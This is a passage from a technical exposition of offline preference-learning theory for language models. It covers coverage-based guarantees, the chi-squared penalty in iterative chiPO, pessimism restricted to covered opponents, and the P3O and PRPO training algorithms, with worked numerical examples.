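In game 1, a ties with everything, so always playing a is a von Neumann winner. In game 2, the same is true of b. If π_ref plays a and b half the time each, it covers both winners with a ratio of 2 but never produces d. Every label in the dataset is a fair coin flip in both games, so the data has the same distribution in both. Both games are preference games, unlike Cui and Du's counterexample.

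Now take any policy π. The duality gap is twice the margin, in ℓ, of π's strongest opponent. In game 1, an opponent who plays c has a margin of π(d), and one who plays d has a margin of π(b) − π(c). In game 2, an opponent who plays d has a margin of π(a) + π(c). Since a maximum is at least as large as an average, the two gaps add up to

2 max{π(d), π(b) − π(c)} + 2[π(a) + π(c)] ≥ π(b) + π(c) + π(d) + 2π(a) ≥ 1.

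At least one gap is therefore 1/2 or more. The same holds for expected gaps, because the data have the same distribution in both games. This lower bound of 1/2 is four times the constant in the theorem, because Huang and colleagues use a looser bound on the sum and then a general-purpose statistical inequality. These games cannot give a lower bound above 1/2, since the strategy that plays b half the time and c and d a quarter of the time each has a gap of exactly 1/2 in both.

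### A worked illustration with three responses

A smaller example, not from the paper, shows the difficulty more clearly. The data compare only responses a and b, which tie, and never include c. Each entry is the first response's win rate.

| | a against b | a against c | b against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| World 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |

The von Neumann winner always plays a in world 1 and b in world 2. If the behavior policy plays each action half the time, the winner's coverage coefficient is 2 in both worlds.

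Let a policy play a, b and c with probabilities p, q and r. In world 1, an opponent who plays a wins with probability 1/2 + r/4, and an opponent who plays c wins with probability 1/2 + q/2 − p/4. World 2 swaps p and q. So in the worse of the two worlds, some opponent's win rate exceeds one half by the largest of

r/4, q/2 − p/4 and p/2 − q/4.

The average of the last two is (p + q)/8 = (1 − r)/8, so the largest is at least the maximum of r/4 and (1 − r)/8. The first term increases with r and the second decreases, and both equal 1/12 at r = 1/3. Every policy therefore does at least as badly as 1/12 in one of the worlds, and the uniform policy achieves exactly 1/12.

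| Policy | Strongest opponent's win rate, world 1 | Strongest opponent's win rate, world 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always a | 0.5 | 1 |
| a and b equally | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Always c | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Uniform | 0.583 | 0.583 |

The safest policy chooses c a third of the time, even though c is absent from the data and is not the winner in either world. PELHF without a KL penalty would find this policy, because it maximizes the worst case over its version space, which would contain both worlds. Pessimism does as well as any method can with these data, but the data are inadequate.

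Under the Bradley–Terry model, this dataset would have been enough. A tie between a and b would mean that they have equal rewards, so c would have the same chance of beating each. If one were optimal, the other would be too, and the learner could pick either. Under general preferences, c can beat one and lose to the other. In world 1, a beats c and c beats b, but a only ties with b, so the example doesn't need a strict cycle.

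A few comparisons of a with c would distinguish world 1 from world 2. In world 2, a never beats c, so one win for a identifies world 1. In world 1, the chance that a loses ten times in a row is about one in a million.

### Why a χ² penalty is stronger than a KL penalty

Since data on the winner can't be enough, the learner needs some coverage of its opponents. It can still protect itself from errors about its own policy, and this is what the χ² penalty does. The divergence is

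χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = ½ · average of (π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) − 1)² over responses y from π_ref.

Expanding the square gives C(π) = 1 + 2χ²(π ‖ π_ref), where C(π) is the coverage coefficient from the scalar case. Penalizing χ² is therefore the same as penalizing poor coverage. C(π) averages the ratio π/π_ref over responses from π, while the KL divergence averages its logarithm.

Suppose a policy samples from π_ref 90% of the time and otherwise writes one particular response that π_ref produces once in a million draws. Its KL divergence from π_ref is about 1.06, while its coverage coefficient is about 10,000. If the response were a million times rarer, the KL divergence would rise only to about 2.4, but the coefficient would rise to 10 billion.

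The coefficient measures risk better because it limits how much an estimation error can grow. If a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on responses from π_ref, its average error under π is at most ε√C(π), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If ε is 0.01, the average error could reach 1 under the policy with a coefficient of 10,000, even though that policy's KL divergence is modest. In a game, both players' responses can be rare under π_ref, and for a single prompt the limit becomes ε√(C(π)C(π′)).

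Huang and colleagues penalize the sum of the two divergences, with strength 1/η. The best policy for a reward r then satisfies

φ(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = η r(x, y) − Z(x), with φ(u) = u + log u,

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A KL penalty alone would have log u in place of φ(u). For large ratios the extra u dominates, so the ratio grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become more than 1 + η times as likely as it is under π_ref, compared with e^η for the KL penalty. At η = 10 these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

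The penalty keeps the KL term because a χ² penalty alone can push a response's probability to exactly zero, where the formula linking rewards to ratios no longer holds. Any positive weight on the KL term prevents this, and the guarantee is the same however small the weight is.

An example with scalar rewards shows how the mixed penalty affects overoptimization. The dataset has n = 1,000 comparisons. The reference policy produces an acceptable response, with reward 1/2, half the time, and each of two rare responses with probability 1/2,000. One rare response has reward 1, and the other has reward 0, as do all remaining responses. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the fitted reward model may swap their rewards. If it does, the KL-penalized policy at η = 32 produces the bad rare response 99.99% of the time. With the mixed penalty, the policy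 produces it 0.8% of the time and the acceptable response 99.2% of the time.

A stronger KL penalty would also have avoided this failure. At η = 7, the KL-penalized policy produces the acceptable response 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues need a more complicated construction to show that in some problems every strength of KL penalty either leads to overoptimization or keeps the policy too close to the reference policy.

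### The algorithm

Iterative χPO takes a dataset in which both responses in every comparison come from π_ref. It first fits a preference model ℓ̂ by least squares, minimizing

Σᵢ (ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺, yᵢ⁻) − 1)²

over a class of candidate functions, where yᵢ⁺ is the preferred response and yᵢ⁻ the rejected one. Although the target is always 1, the fit doesn't make every winner a certain winner. Every candidate must satisfy ℓ(y, y′) = −ℓ(y′, y), so when y beats y′ with probability P, the loss is smallest on average at ℓ(y, y′) = 2P − 1, the correct value.

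The algorithm then samples m more pairs of responses from π_ref, and these need no labels. It starts with π₁ = π_ref, and each round has two steps.

1. Sample an opponent's response b_t from the current policy π_t, and give every response y the reward r_t(y) = ℓ̂(y, b_t).
2. Fit the next policy to these rewards by regression on the m pairs.

On average, the reward in the first step is 2P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1, which is SPO's reward computed from a fitted preference model. The second step resembles the regression in REBEL, but with φ in place of the logarithm. Write s_t(y) for φ(π_t(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), which measures how far the policy has raised or lowered y. An exact fit would satisfy

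s_{t+1}(y) − s_{t+1}(y′) = {s_t(y) − s_t(y′) + λη[r_t(y) − r_t(y′)]} / (1 + λ)

for every pair, where λ is a step size. The rewards push the two responses apart, and dividing by 1 + λ pulls the policy back toward π_ref. As in SPO's theorem, the output is the average policy over all T rounds.

Every step is ordinary supervised learning. This is the main practical advantage over PELHF. The theorem still asks for an impractical number of rounds. It sets

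T = mn/(nV² + m), η = √T and λ = 1/T,

where V, which is at least 2, limits the size of the regression's predictions. When m is much larger than nV², T is close to n, so 10,000 comparisons would call for nearly 10,000 rounds, each of which trains a language model. The theorem also assumes that the preference class contains the true function, and that the policy class contains the exact solution of every update the algorithm might need to make. The second assumption is stronger than its counterpart for scalar rewards, because it covers every candidate preference function and every possible current policy.

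### The guarantee and its trade-off

Call an opponent covered at level C if its χ² divergence from π_ref is at most C for every prompt. Let lost(C) be the difference, measured in ℓ, between the results of the strongest opponent of π̂ overall and the strongest covered opponent. Theorem 7.2 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the duality gap of π̂ is at most a constant times

min over C ≥ 1 of { lost(C) + C · [V log(|Π|/δ)/√m + log(|Π||𝒫|/δ)/√n] },

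where Π is the policy class and 𝒫 is the preference class. A low C ignores some dangerous opponents, and a high C multiplies the statistical error in the brackets. The learner doesn't have to choose C, because the algorithm is the same for every value and the bound holds for the best one.

The three-response example shows the trade-off if π_ref now produces c once in a hundred draws. Suppose the learned policy plays a and b equally often, so c beats it 62.5% of the time. Suppose also that the theorem's constant is 1 and the statistical error is 0.003 in win probability per unit of C.

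| Most that a covered opponent can play c | C | Lost win rate | Statistical error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1 | 0.106 | 0.003 | 0.109 |
| 40% | 7.7 | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.098 |
| 100% | 49.5 | 0 | 0.149 | 0.149 |

The middle row gives the best bound of the three. With ten times less statistical error, the last row would be the best.

In the proof, the pessimism comes from the penalty. The preference model's error on a match between a covered opponent and π_t can grow with the square root of C(π_t), which the data do not bound. The penalty lowers the value of π_t in proportion to C(π_t), so it offsets this error except for a remainder of order ηCε², where ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on the data. The penalty also introduces a bias of order C/η, since a covered opponent may itself be far from π_ref. Setting η to about 1/ε makes both terms of order Cε. A KL penalty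 grows too slowly to offset an error that scales with the square root of C(π_t).

This protects the learner only from errors about its own responses. If the strongest opponent plays responses that π_ref almost never generates, lost(C) stays large, as the impossibility theorem implies.

### When the guarantee improves on unilateral coverage

Huang and colleagues show that, up to constants, the bound is never worse than one based on the unilateral coefficient C_uni that Gao and colleagues use. When C is the largest χ² divergence of any policy, lost(C) is zero and C is at most C_uni. In the running example of the A, B, C cycle with a uniform reference policy, every policy has a divergence of at most 1, while C_uni is about 5.1.

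The improvement is much larger when the badly covered responses are also bad. Gibberish raises C_uni, but an opponent that writes it would lose, so leaving that opponent out of the covered set adds nothing to the bound. An opponent that samples only from the best 1% of the reference policy's responses makes each of them 100 times as likely, so its coverage coefficient is 100 and its divergence is 49.5. If no opponent does much better against π̂ than this one, the bound at C = 49.5 has a small first term, however many texts the model could write.

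The guarantee gives no useful bound in the opposite case, where a rare response is also strong. In the a-b-c example, π_ref never writes c, so the covered opponents mix only a and b. Iterative χPO gives both responses a reward of zero and stays at π_ref, so c beats it 62.5% of the time in either world. This loss of 0.125 in win rate doesn't shrink with more data, and it is larger than the uniform policy's loss of 1/12 because iterative χPO can't use c as a hedge. For a language model, the analogous problem would arise on a prompt where the reference policy writes a correct proof once in a billion attempts, because an opponent that always writes one has a coefficient of at least a billion.

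Another limitation is that lost(C) depends on the learned policy, which nobody knows in advance. A developer can be sure of a good result only if every policy the algorithm might return has a nearly optimal opponent among the covered ones. The refined theorem of Ye and colleagues requires a suitable opponent only for π⋆, but it targets the regularized Nash policy, while iterative χPO targets the von Neumann winner.

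Even where the bound isn't empty, it can demand a great deal of data. If the logarithm is 40, C is 50 and unlabeled pairs are unlimited, a gap of 0.1 takes about 400 million comparisons with the constant set to 1. (Huang and colleagues put the requirement for a gap of ε at order C/ε², but their bound implies C²/ε².)

### Whether the dependence on coverage can be improved

For scalar rewards, the best possible error grows with the square root of coverage. Theorem 7.2 has a factor of C instead, and Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, give evidence that this factor does not just come from a loose step in the proof. They study a learner who receives a fitted preference model and knows only its root-mean-square error ε on pairs from the reference policy.

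Their lower bound uses K equally likely responses. The fitted model has y₁ beating every other response by a margin of δ above one half, and all the others tying. In one world, y₁'s true margin over y₂ is 3δ. In the other, y₂ beats y₁ by δ. The model is wrong by 2δ in either case, but only about one pair, so ε is just 2√2·δ/K. A policy that often plays y₁ does badly in the second world, and one that rarely plays it does badly in the first. For any policy, the worse of the two duality gaps is at least

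δ = εK/(2√2).

With 100 responses and an error of 0.004, the gap is at least 0.14. In this game, K is also the largest coverage coefficient of any policy, so the gap grows in proportion to coverage, with each player contributing a factor of √K.

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the relevant quantity is coverage of all policies, not just the winner. Their construction doesn't separate the two, because the winner plays a single response and so its coefficient is also K. Theorem 7.1 does separate them, because learning is impossible there even though the winner's coefficient is 2.

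### Corrupted and private labels

In *SquareχPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend iterative χPO to unreliable labels. They suppose that each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary distribution instead of from people's preferences. They also allow each label to be deliberately flipped with a known probability f, to protect the privacy of the people who gave the labels. The learner corrects for these flips by multiplying the labels, coded as 1 and −1, by c = 1/(1 − 2f) before fitting the preference model. The self-play step doesn't change, because it uses no labels.

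When the corruption comes before the deliberate flips, the guarantee keeps its form, but the expression in brackets becomes

V log(|Π|/δ)/√m + c√(log(|𝒫||Π|/δ)/n) + √(α log(|Π|/δ)).

Flipping a quarter of the labels gives c = 2, so the second term needs four times as many comparisons to reach the same size. If the corruption comes after the flips, the last term also grows by a factor of √c, because the correction then magnifies the corrupted labels too. Corruption is the more serious problem, since its term doesn't shrink with more data. With 1% of labels corrupted and a logarithmic factor equal to 20, that term is about 0.45 before multiplying by C. Zhou and colleagues believe a better analysis could improve the dependence on α.

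### What the experiments cover

Huang and colleagues tested only the scalar-reward version of χPO, which is DPO with φ in place of the logarithm and uses no general preference model or self-play. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table shows win rates in percent, with standard errors over three runs.

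| η | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 20 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 200 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
| 200 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 200 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

With a weak penalty, DPO collapses but χPO doesn't, as the theory predicts. At their best settings, the two methods are within a standard error of each other, so χPO is mainly useful because it is more robust to a poor choice of η or to training for too long. χPO still fell from 56.5% to 48.0% after four passes at η = 20, so the χ² term reduces overoptimization without eliminating it.

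Hosseini and colleagues tested a preference game on language models, but without a χ² penalty. Their Best-of-Nash method does not change the model's weights. For each prompt, it samples 64 responses, has a preference model compare every pair, solves the resulting game and draws the answer from its equilibrium. With an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model, this raised the win rate against reference answers from 62.9% to 73.5% on Reddit summaries, from 44.1% to 68.8% on the HelpSteer2 dataset and from 23.9% to 48.8% on UltraFeedback. Each test used 100 prompts, with another language model as judge.

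These gains don't confirm the coverage bound. The Best-of-Nash theorem requires the number of samples to be at least 4 log(2/ε) times the largest coverage coefficient, which is at least the number of possible responses. At ε = 0.1, 64 samples would be enough only for a model with at most five possible responses.

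## Restricting the opponent to responses the data covers

Iterative χPO has a weak guarantee when a strong opponent plays responses that the dataset lacks, and the impossibility theorem shows that no other algorithm can fully solve this problem. In *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025) instead seek only a policy that at least ties every opponent the data cover. They argue that trying to match opponents outside the data as well can make a pessimistic learner, such as PELHF, choose a bad policy.

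### A response nobody has judged

Their example has one prompt, three responses and no KL penalty. The dataset shows with certainty that response y₁ always beats y₂. The behavior policy π_b never produces y₃, so the version space allows y₃ any win rate from 0 to 1 against each of the others. The learner looks for the policy with the highest worst-case win rate over all opponents and all preference functions in the version space.

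Let the policy play y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Win rates are linear in the opponent's policy, so it is enough to check opponents who always play the same response.

| Opponent | Worst preference function | Policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Always y₁ | y₁ always beats y₃ | p₁/2 |
| Always y₂ | y₂ always beats y₃ | p₁ + p₂/2 |
| Always y₃ | y₃ always beats y₁ and y₂ | p₃/2 |

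The middle entry is never below p₁/2, so the worst case is the smaller of p₁/2 and p₃/2. Since p₁ + p₃ is at most 1, this can't exceed 1/4, and only the policy (1/2, 0, 1/2) reaches 1/4. The pessimistic policy therefore plays y₃ half the time, although nobody has ever judged it. (The paper's appendix gets the right answer, but it derives the p₃/2 bound with y₁ and y₂ always beating y₃, when they have to lose to it.)

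With scalar rewards, pessimism makes the learner avoid y₃, because the worst plausible case gives y₃ the lowest allowed reward. In a game, pessimism has the opposite effect, because an opponent might play y₃, and y₃ might beat every other response. The learner knows in advance only that y₃ ties with itself, so the only sure protection against y₃ is to play it too.

To see what this protection costs, let γ be the true probability that y₁ beats y₃. Against the pessimistic policy, y₁ ties half the time and faces y₃ half the time, so it wins with probability

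(1/2)(1/2) + (1/2)γ = 1/4 + γ/2.

Gupta and colleagues give 1/2 + γ/2 in the only version of their paper available as of January 2026. That can't be right, because at γ = 1 y₁ would win every time against a policy that itself plays y₁ half the time. The correction slightly changes the conclusion. The printed formula implies that people prefer y₁ to the pessimistic policy whenever γ is above 0, but they do so only when γ is above 1/2. y₁ wins at most 75% of the time, which is consistent with the pessimistic policy's guarantee of winning at least 25%.

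Gupta and colleagues also claim that a pessimistic policy can lose to a covered one by an arbitrarily large margin. Showing this takes more than three responses. With k unseen responses, the same calculation gives a policy that plays y₁ and each unseen response with probability 1/(k + 1), and guarantees a win rate of only 1/(2(k + 1)). If k is 99, the policy plays unseen responses 99% of the time. If y₁ in fact beats all of them, it beats this policy 99.5% of the time.

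The problem in this example depends heavily on the missing KL penalty. If the reference policy never produces y₃ either, any KL penalty, however weak, removes the problem, because both players would incur an infinite penalty for playing y₃. If the reference policy produces y₃ once in a million draws, the e^η limit on probability ratios also applies to the pessimistic policy, so it plays y₃ at most 2.7 times in a million at η = 1 and at most about 2% of the time at η = 10. The example therefore shows a risk of pessimism with a weak penalty. PELHF includes a penalty, and with a strong one its policy would barely hedge.

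### Which opponents count as covered

The remedy is to let the opponent choose only from a covered policy set. For a constant C ≥ 1, any two policies π and π′ in this set must satisfy

E[(Q₁(y ≻ y′) − Q₂(y ≻ y′))²] ≤ C · E_data[(Q₁(y ≻ y′) − Q₂(y ≻ y′))²]

for every two preference functions Q₁ and Q₂ in the version space. On the left, y comes from π and y′ from π′. On the right, both come independently from π_b. So if two functions nearly agree on the kind of pairs in the dataset, they must also nearly agree on any match between covered policies. (The condition applies to pairs of policies, so more than one set can satisfy it. Gupta and colleagues take π_b to be a member, and their proof works for any such set that can't be enlarged.)

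One way to satisfy the condition is to limit probability ratios. If neither policy makes any response more than √C times as likely as π_b does, the squared disagreement grows by at most a factor of C. With C = 4, the set can include every policy that at most doubles the probability π_b gives each response.

The condition can also hold when the ratios are unbounded. Gupta and colleagues show that if the preference functions are linear in known features, the data only need to vary enough in the feature directions that matter for the covered policies' matches. An opponent could then produce texts that π_b never produces and still count as covered, because the preference functions generalize to those texts.

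The restricted pessimistic policy solves

max over π of min over covered π′, and over Q in the version space, of J_Q(π, π′).

Only the opponent is restricted. The learner may still choose any policy, including one outside the covered set.

In the example, every function in the version space agrees about y₁ and y₂, so the right side of the coverage condition is zero. A policy that ever plays y₃ makes the left side positive when matched with π_b, so no value of C satisfies the condition. The covered opponents are the mixtures of y₁ and y₂, so the last row of the earlier table no longer applies. The worst case is then p₁/2, and the best policy is (1, 0, 0), with a guarantee of 1/2. Playing y₃ no longer protects against any covered opponent, and in the worst case it loses to both other responses, so the learner avoids it just as it would with scalar rewards.

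### The guarantee and its proof

Lemma 3.2 states that the restricted pessimistic policy π̂ satisfies

P(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε)

for every covered policy π, provided that the version space contains the true preference function P. Here ε is an upper limit on how much any two functions in the version space disagree on the data. It bounds the average of |Q₁(y ≻ y′) − Q₂(y ≻ y′)| when both responses come from π_b. In the three-response example ε is 0, so the lemma promises a win rate of at least 1/2 against any mixture of y₁ and y₂.

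The proof compares π̂ with a policy w, the von Neumann winner of the true game when both players must choose covered policies. A mixture of two covered policies is also covered, so the minimax theorem applies to this restricted game and w exists. By symmetry, w wins at least half the time against every covered policy.

Write L(π, π′) for the lowest win rate of π against π′ over the version space, and let π̃ be the covered opponent for whom L(w, π̃) is smallest. Then for every covered π,

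P(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ min over covered π′ of L(π̂, π′) ≥ L(w, π̃).

The first inequality holds because P is in the version space and π is one of the covered opponents. The second holds because π̂ has the best worst case among the policies the learner could have chosen, including w.

It remains to show that L(w, π̃) is not far below 1/2. The true win rate P(w ≻ π̃) is at least 1/2, so the shortfall is at most the difference between P and some other function in the version space on the match between w and π̃. Both policies are covered. Let ρ be the largest root-mean-square disagreement between two functions in the version space on pairs from π_b. By the coverage condition, the difference on this match is at most √C·ρ, and therefore

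P(π̂ ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 − √C·ρ.

Win rates differ by at most 1, so the square of a difference is never larger than its absolute value, and ρ² ≤ ε. That gives 1/2 − √(Cε), which is already better than the lemma. The extra factor of 2 comes from a detour through another measure of distance between probabilities. (The printed proof also subtracts the smallest error in the version space where it needs the largest. The smallest is zero, since P is in the set, but ε limits the largest too, so the lemma survives.)

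The bound with ρ is much stronger when the functions disagree a little on every pair. If every disagreement is 0.01 and C = 4, both ε and ρ are 0.01. The lemma then guarantees a win rate of only 0.10, while the bound with ρ guarantees 0.48. The bound with ρ also improves faster with more data. If ρ shrinks like 1/√n, so does the error in this bound, but the lemma's error can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/4).

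As in the scalar proof, errors about π̂ don't appear in the bound, even if π̂ plays responses that the data barely cover.

The lemma refers to the objective with a KL penalty, but its proof omits the penalty. The same argument works for the regularized payoff J. For raw win rates, it allows an extra loss of up to η⁻¹ KL(π ‖ π_ref) against a covered rival π. For example, if the reference policy plays y₁ and y₂ equally often, the extra loss against a rival that always plays y₁ can be up to about 0.07 at η = 10.

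### Safe against covered rivals only

Gupta and colleagues defend the new target on practical grounds. Preference datasets for language models are small and cover only a tiny fraction of the texts a model could write, so they see no hope of satisfying unilateral coverage. In the three-response example, no policy satisfies it because the data include no comparisons with y₃. Both the guarantee of Cui and Du and the relaxed one of Zhang, Bai and Jiang are then vacuous. Gupta and colleagues compare their result to the single-policy guarantee that pessimism provides with scalar rewards.

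This comparison holds only partly, because with general preferences a policy can match every covered rival and still lose to an opponent that one of those rivals would have beaten. This can't happen with a scalar reward, because a policy that matches a covered rival has at least as high a reward, so no third policy can have a larger advantage over it than over the rival.

In World 1 of the a-b-c example, for instance, the data contain only a and b, which tie, so always playing a and always playing b both satisfy the lemma perfectly. But a beats the unseen response c 75% of the time, while b always loses to it. The restricted objective gives the learner no reason to prefer a over b.

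Whether the restriction helps in the y₁-y₂-y₃ example depends on how good y₃ really is. The table gives each policy's true win rate against its strongest opponent, with y₃ allowed as an opponent.

| True chance that y₁ beats y₃ | Restricted: always y₁ | Unrestricted: y₁ and y₃ equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

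If the unseen response y₃ is better than y₁, the restricted policy does worse than one that hedges, and in the extreme case it loses every time to an opponent who plays y₃. If y₃ is worse than y₁, the policy that hedges gives the worse response half the time.

Hedging against a large number of unseen responses achieves almost nothing. With 99 of them, the unrestricted policy guarantees a win rate of only 0.5%, so a developer who restricts the opponent loses very little by giving up that guarantee. Most texts missing from a preference dataset are probably worse than the ones in it, which also favors the restriction. This second argument is weaker because the opponent would pick the best missing text, and among so many there may well be one that beats anything in the data.

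The developer also has to choose C before training, which iterative χPO does not require. A larger C includes more opponents but allows a larger error against each.

### A test on three responses

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on small games with three responses. They varied the probability of sampling y₃ from 0 to 0.2, split the rest equally between y₁ and y₂, and searched by brute force over the learner's policy, the opponent's policy and the version space. The search used KL penalties in place of a strict covered set. In the restricted version, a tenth of the opponent's penalty was for moving away from π_b and the rest for moving away from π_ref. They compared this with ordinary pessimism, where the whole penalty is for moving away from π_ref, and with the equilibrium of the fitted preference model without pessimism.

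The main test used a game whose von Neumann winner plays y₃ 10% of the time. Across ten random seeds, the restricted version did consistently well, and its advantage was clearest when y₃ was very rare in the data. In games where the true winner favors y₃, learners without pessimism could do well, since a few samples of y₃ may be enough for them to weight it correctly. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the restricted version is a safe default for a developer who doesn't know which case applies.

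The scoring favors that conclusion because each policy's score was its lowest win rate against any covered response, which is what the restricted objective is designed to keep high. The score does not penalize a policy that would lose badly to an uncovered y₃.

Gupta and colleagues also describe the main test as one where y₃ is the worse response, but the 10% weight doesn't support this. The von Neumann winner ties with every response it plays. If the three responses form a cycle and the winner plays all of them, its weight on y₃ is proportional to the margin between y₁ and y₂, so a low weight would mean y₁ and y₂ are closely matched.

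The penalty also only loosely approximates restricting the opponent to the covered set. Even a tenth of the penalty rules out y₃ completely if y₃ never appears in the data. But if y₃ is 500 times rarer than y₁ in the data and equally likely under the reference policy, a tenth of the penalty leaves the opponent's weight on y₃ at 54% of its weight on y₁, before accounting for win rates.

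## P3O, a pessimistic training algorithm for language models

A computer can solve the restricted objective by brute force when there are three responses, but with a language model it can't list the covered opponents, find the strongest of them, or search the whole version space for the worst preference function. Gupta and colleagues replace each of these steps with one that gradient descent can handle, and call the result Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O). The replacements make it possible to train a large model, but they remove most of the connection to the guarantee.

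### From the restricted objective to a trainable one

The first replacement is for the covered set. P3O lets the opponent play any policy but penalizes it for moving away from the behavior policy π_b as well as from the reference policy. The learner solves

max over π of min over Q and π′ of { Q(π ≻ π′) − η⁻¹ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + η⁻¹ [(1 − α) KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) + α KL(π′ ‖ π_b)] },

where Q is any preference function in the version space. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the opponent's penalty that depends on the data. At α = 0 this is PELHF's objective, with no restriction to the data at all. Any larger α restricts the opponent only loosely, as in the three-response test. Gupta and colleagues call the replacement lossy, but they point out that it applies to the opponent and affects the learner only through the win rate.

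Up to a constant, the opponent's two penalties equal a single penalty η⁻¹ KL(π′ ‖ π_mix), where π_mix(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)^(1−α) · π_b(y)^α. For a fixed π and Q, the strongest opponent therefore has a softmax form,

π′(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(−η Q(π ≻ y)),

which tilts π_mix toward the responses that π tends to lose to. Substituting this formula removes the opponent from the problem and leaves

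max over π of min over Q of { −η⁻¹ log E[exp(−η Q(π ≻ y))] − η⁻¹ KL(π ‖ π_ref) },

where E is the average over responses y from π_mix. (The main text of the paper leaves out the η⁻¹ before the logarithm, but the derivation in its appendix includes it.)

The term with the logarithm is a soft minimum of the policy's win rates. In the running example, a policy that always plays A wins 50% of the time against A, 90% against B and 40% against C. If π_mix is uniform, the soft minimum is 0.58 at η = 1, 0.48 at η = 10 and 0.41 at η = 100. As η grows and the penalty weakens, the soft minimum moves from near the average win rate, 0.60, toward the worst one, 0.40.

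The soft minimum is hard to train on because a training batch contains only a few sampled responses, and the logarithm of a batch average is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. With a single sampled response, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the estimate averages 0.60 whatever η is and no longer includes any pessimism about C.

To avoid this, Gupta and colleagues borrow a bound from variational inference, a family of methods for approximating such averages. For every policy π′,

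−η⁻¹ log E[exp(−η Q(π ≻ y))] ≤ Q(π ≻ π′) + η⁻¹ KL(π′ ‖ π_mix),

with equality only when π′ is the strongest opponent. Once π′ has been chosen, the KL term depends on neither π nor Q, so training can ignore it. (The appendix gives this term the wrong sign, which makes no difference to the algorithm for the same reason.) What remains is an ordinary win rate against π′, which is easy to estimate from samples. In effect, the bound brings back the opponent that the previous step removed, except that the developer now chooses it.

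P3O builds its opponent from π̄, a moving average of the policy's own past versions. Gupta and colleagues motivate this by comparing the softmax form of the strongest opponent with the multiplicative updates used in self-play. They don't prove that the average stays close to the strongest opponent. The two do coincide in the important case where α = 0 and there is no uncertainty about the preferences, because the regularized Nash policy is then its own best response and therefore its own strongest opponent.

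Finally, P3O replaces the version space with a single preference model Q, which starts as the fitted model P̂ and is penalized for moving away from it. This penalty takes the place of the limit on how badly Q may fit the data. Gupta and colleagues measure the fit against P̂ instead of the recorded labels so that they don't have to load the dataset during training. This is reasonable if P̂ is accurate on the kind of pairs in the dataset.

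### The training loop

The final objective is

J(π, Q) = Q(π ≻ π_opp) − η⁻¹ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ D(P̂ ‖ Q),

where π_opp is proportional to π̄(y)^(1−α) · π_b(y)^α. D is the average KL divergence between the win probabilities that P̂ and Q assign to a pair of responses from π_b, and λ is the strength of that penalty. (The paper prints a minus sign before λ. Since training lowers J with respect to Q, a minus sign would drive Q away from P̂ instead of holding it close.)

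Training starts with π and π̄ equal to π_ref and with Q equal to P̂. Each round has four steps.

1. Form the opponent π_opp from π̄ and π_b.
2. Adjust the policy's weights by a gradient step that raises J.
3. Adjust the preference model's weights by a gradient step that lowers J.
4. Move the average toward the current policy, π̄ ← γπ + (1 − γ)π̄, for a fixed γ between 0 and 1.

The third step distinguishes P3O from SPO and other self-play methods, which keep the preference model fixed while the policy trains. Take the earlier dataset with only three comparisons of A with C, where P̂ gives A a 0.90 probability of beating B and a 0.67 probability of beating C. Let λ = 10, average D over the recorded pairs, and suppose the policy always plays A. If the opponent always plays B, minimizing J lowers A's estimated win rate only to 0.88, because a much lower estimate would contradict half the data.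 If the opponent always plays C, the estimate falls to 0.01, because three comparisons out of 2,003 have very little weight in D. The same penalty thus produces a small correction on a well-covered pair and a very large one on a poorly covered pair, much as a version space would.

However, this correction depends on the policy and its opponent being different. If they are the same, the policy's win rate is 1/2 under every preference function, and Q is only pulled back toward P̂. So the preference model penalizes whatever the policy has recently started doing more often than its moving average, though the policy can keep such a behavior if the data support it well enough.

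Suppose that α = 0, that π and π̄ both equal the regularized Nash policy of P̂, and that Q equals P̂. Then none of the updates changes anything, because the policy is already the best response to its opponent, nothing in the objective moves Q away from P̂, and the average already equals the policy. In the dataset above, with a weak KL penalty, the policy at this fixed point is close to always playing A, which is the mistake that self-play on P̂ makes without pessimism. P3O may never reach this fixed point, and others can exist because D ignores pairs that π_b never produces. But the objective alone doesn't rule out the mistake, so any protection must come from the path that training takes or from where the developer stops it.

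The developer also has to set six numbers: α, η, λ, γ and a learning rate for each of the two models.

### PRPO, the Bradley–Terry version

Pessimistic Reward-based Policy Optimization (PRPO) uses the same loop with a reward model in place of the preference model. It sets Q(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), starts r at the fitted reward r̂, and trains r against the policy. D then compares the win probabilities implied by r with those implied by r̂. PRPO can't represent cyclic preferences, so comparing it with P3O gives some indication of whether the more general model helps.

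Gupta and colleagues also relate PRPO to earlier pessimistic methods for scalar rewards. If the payoff is the log-odds of winning instead of the probability, the first term of J becomes

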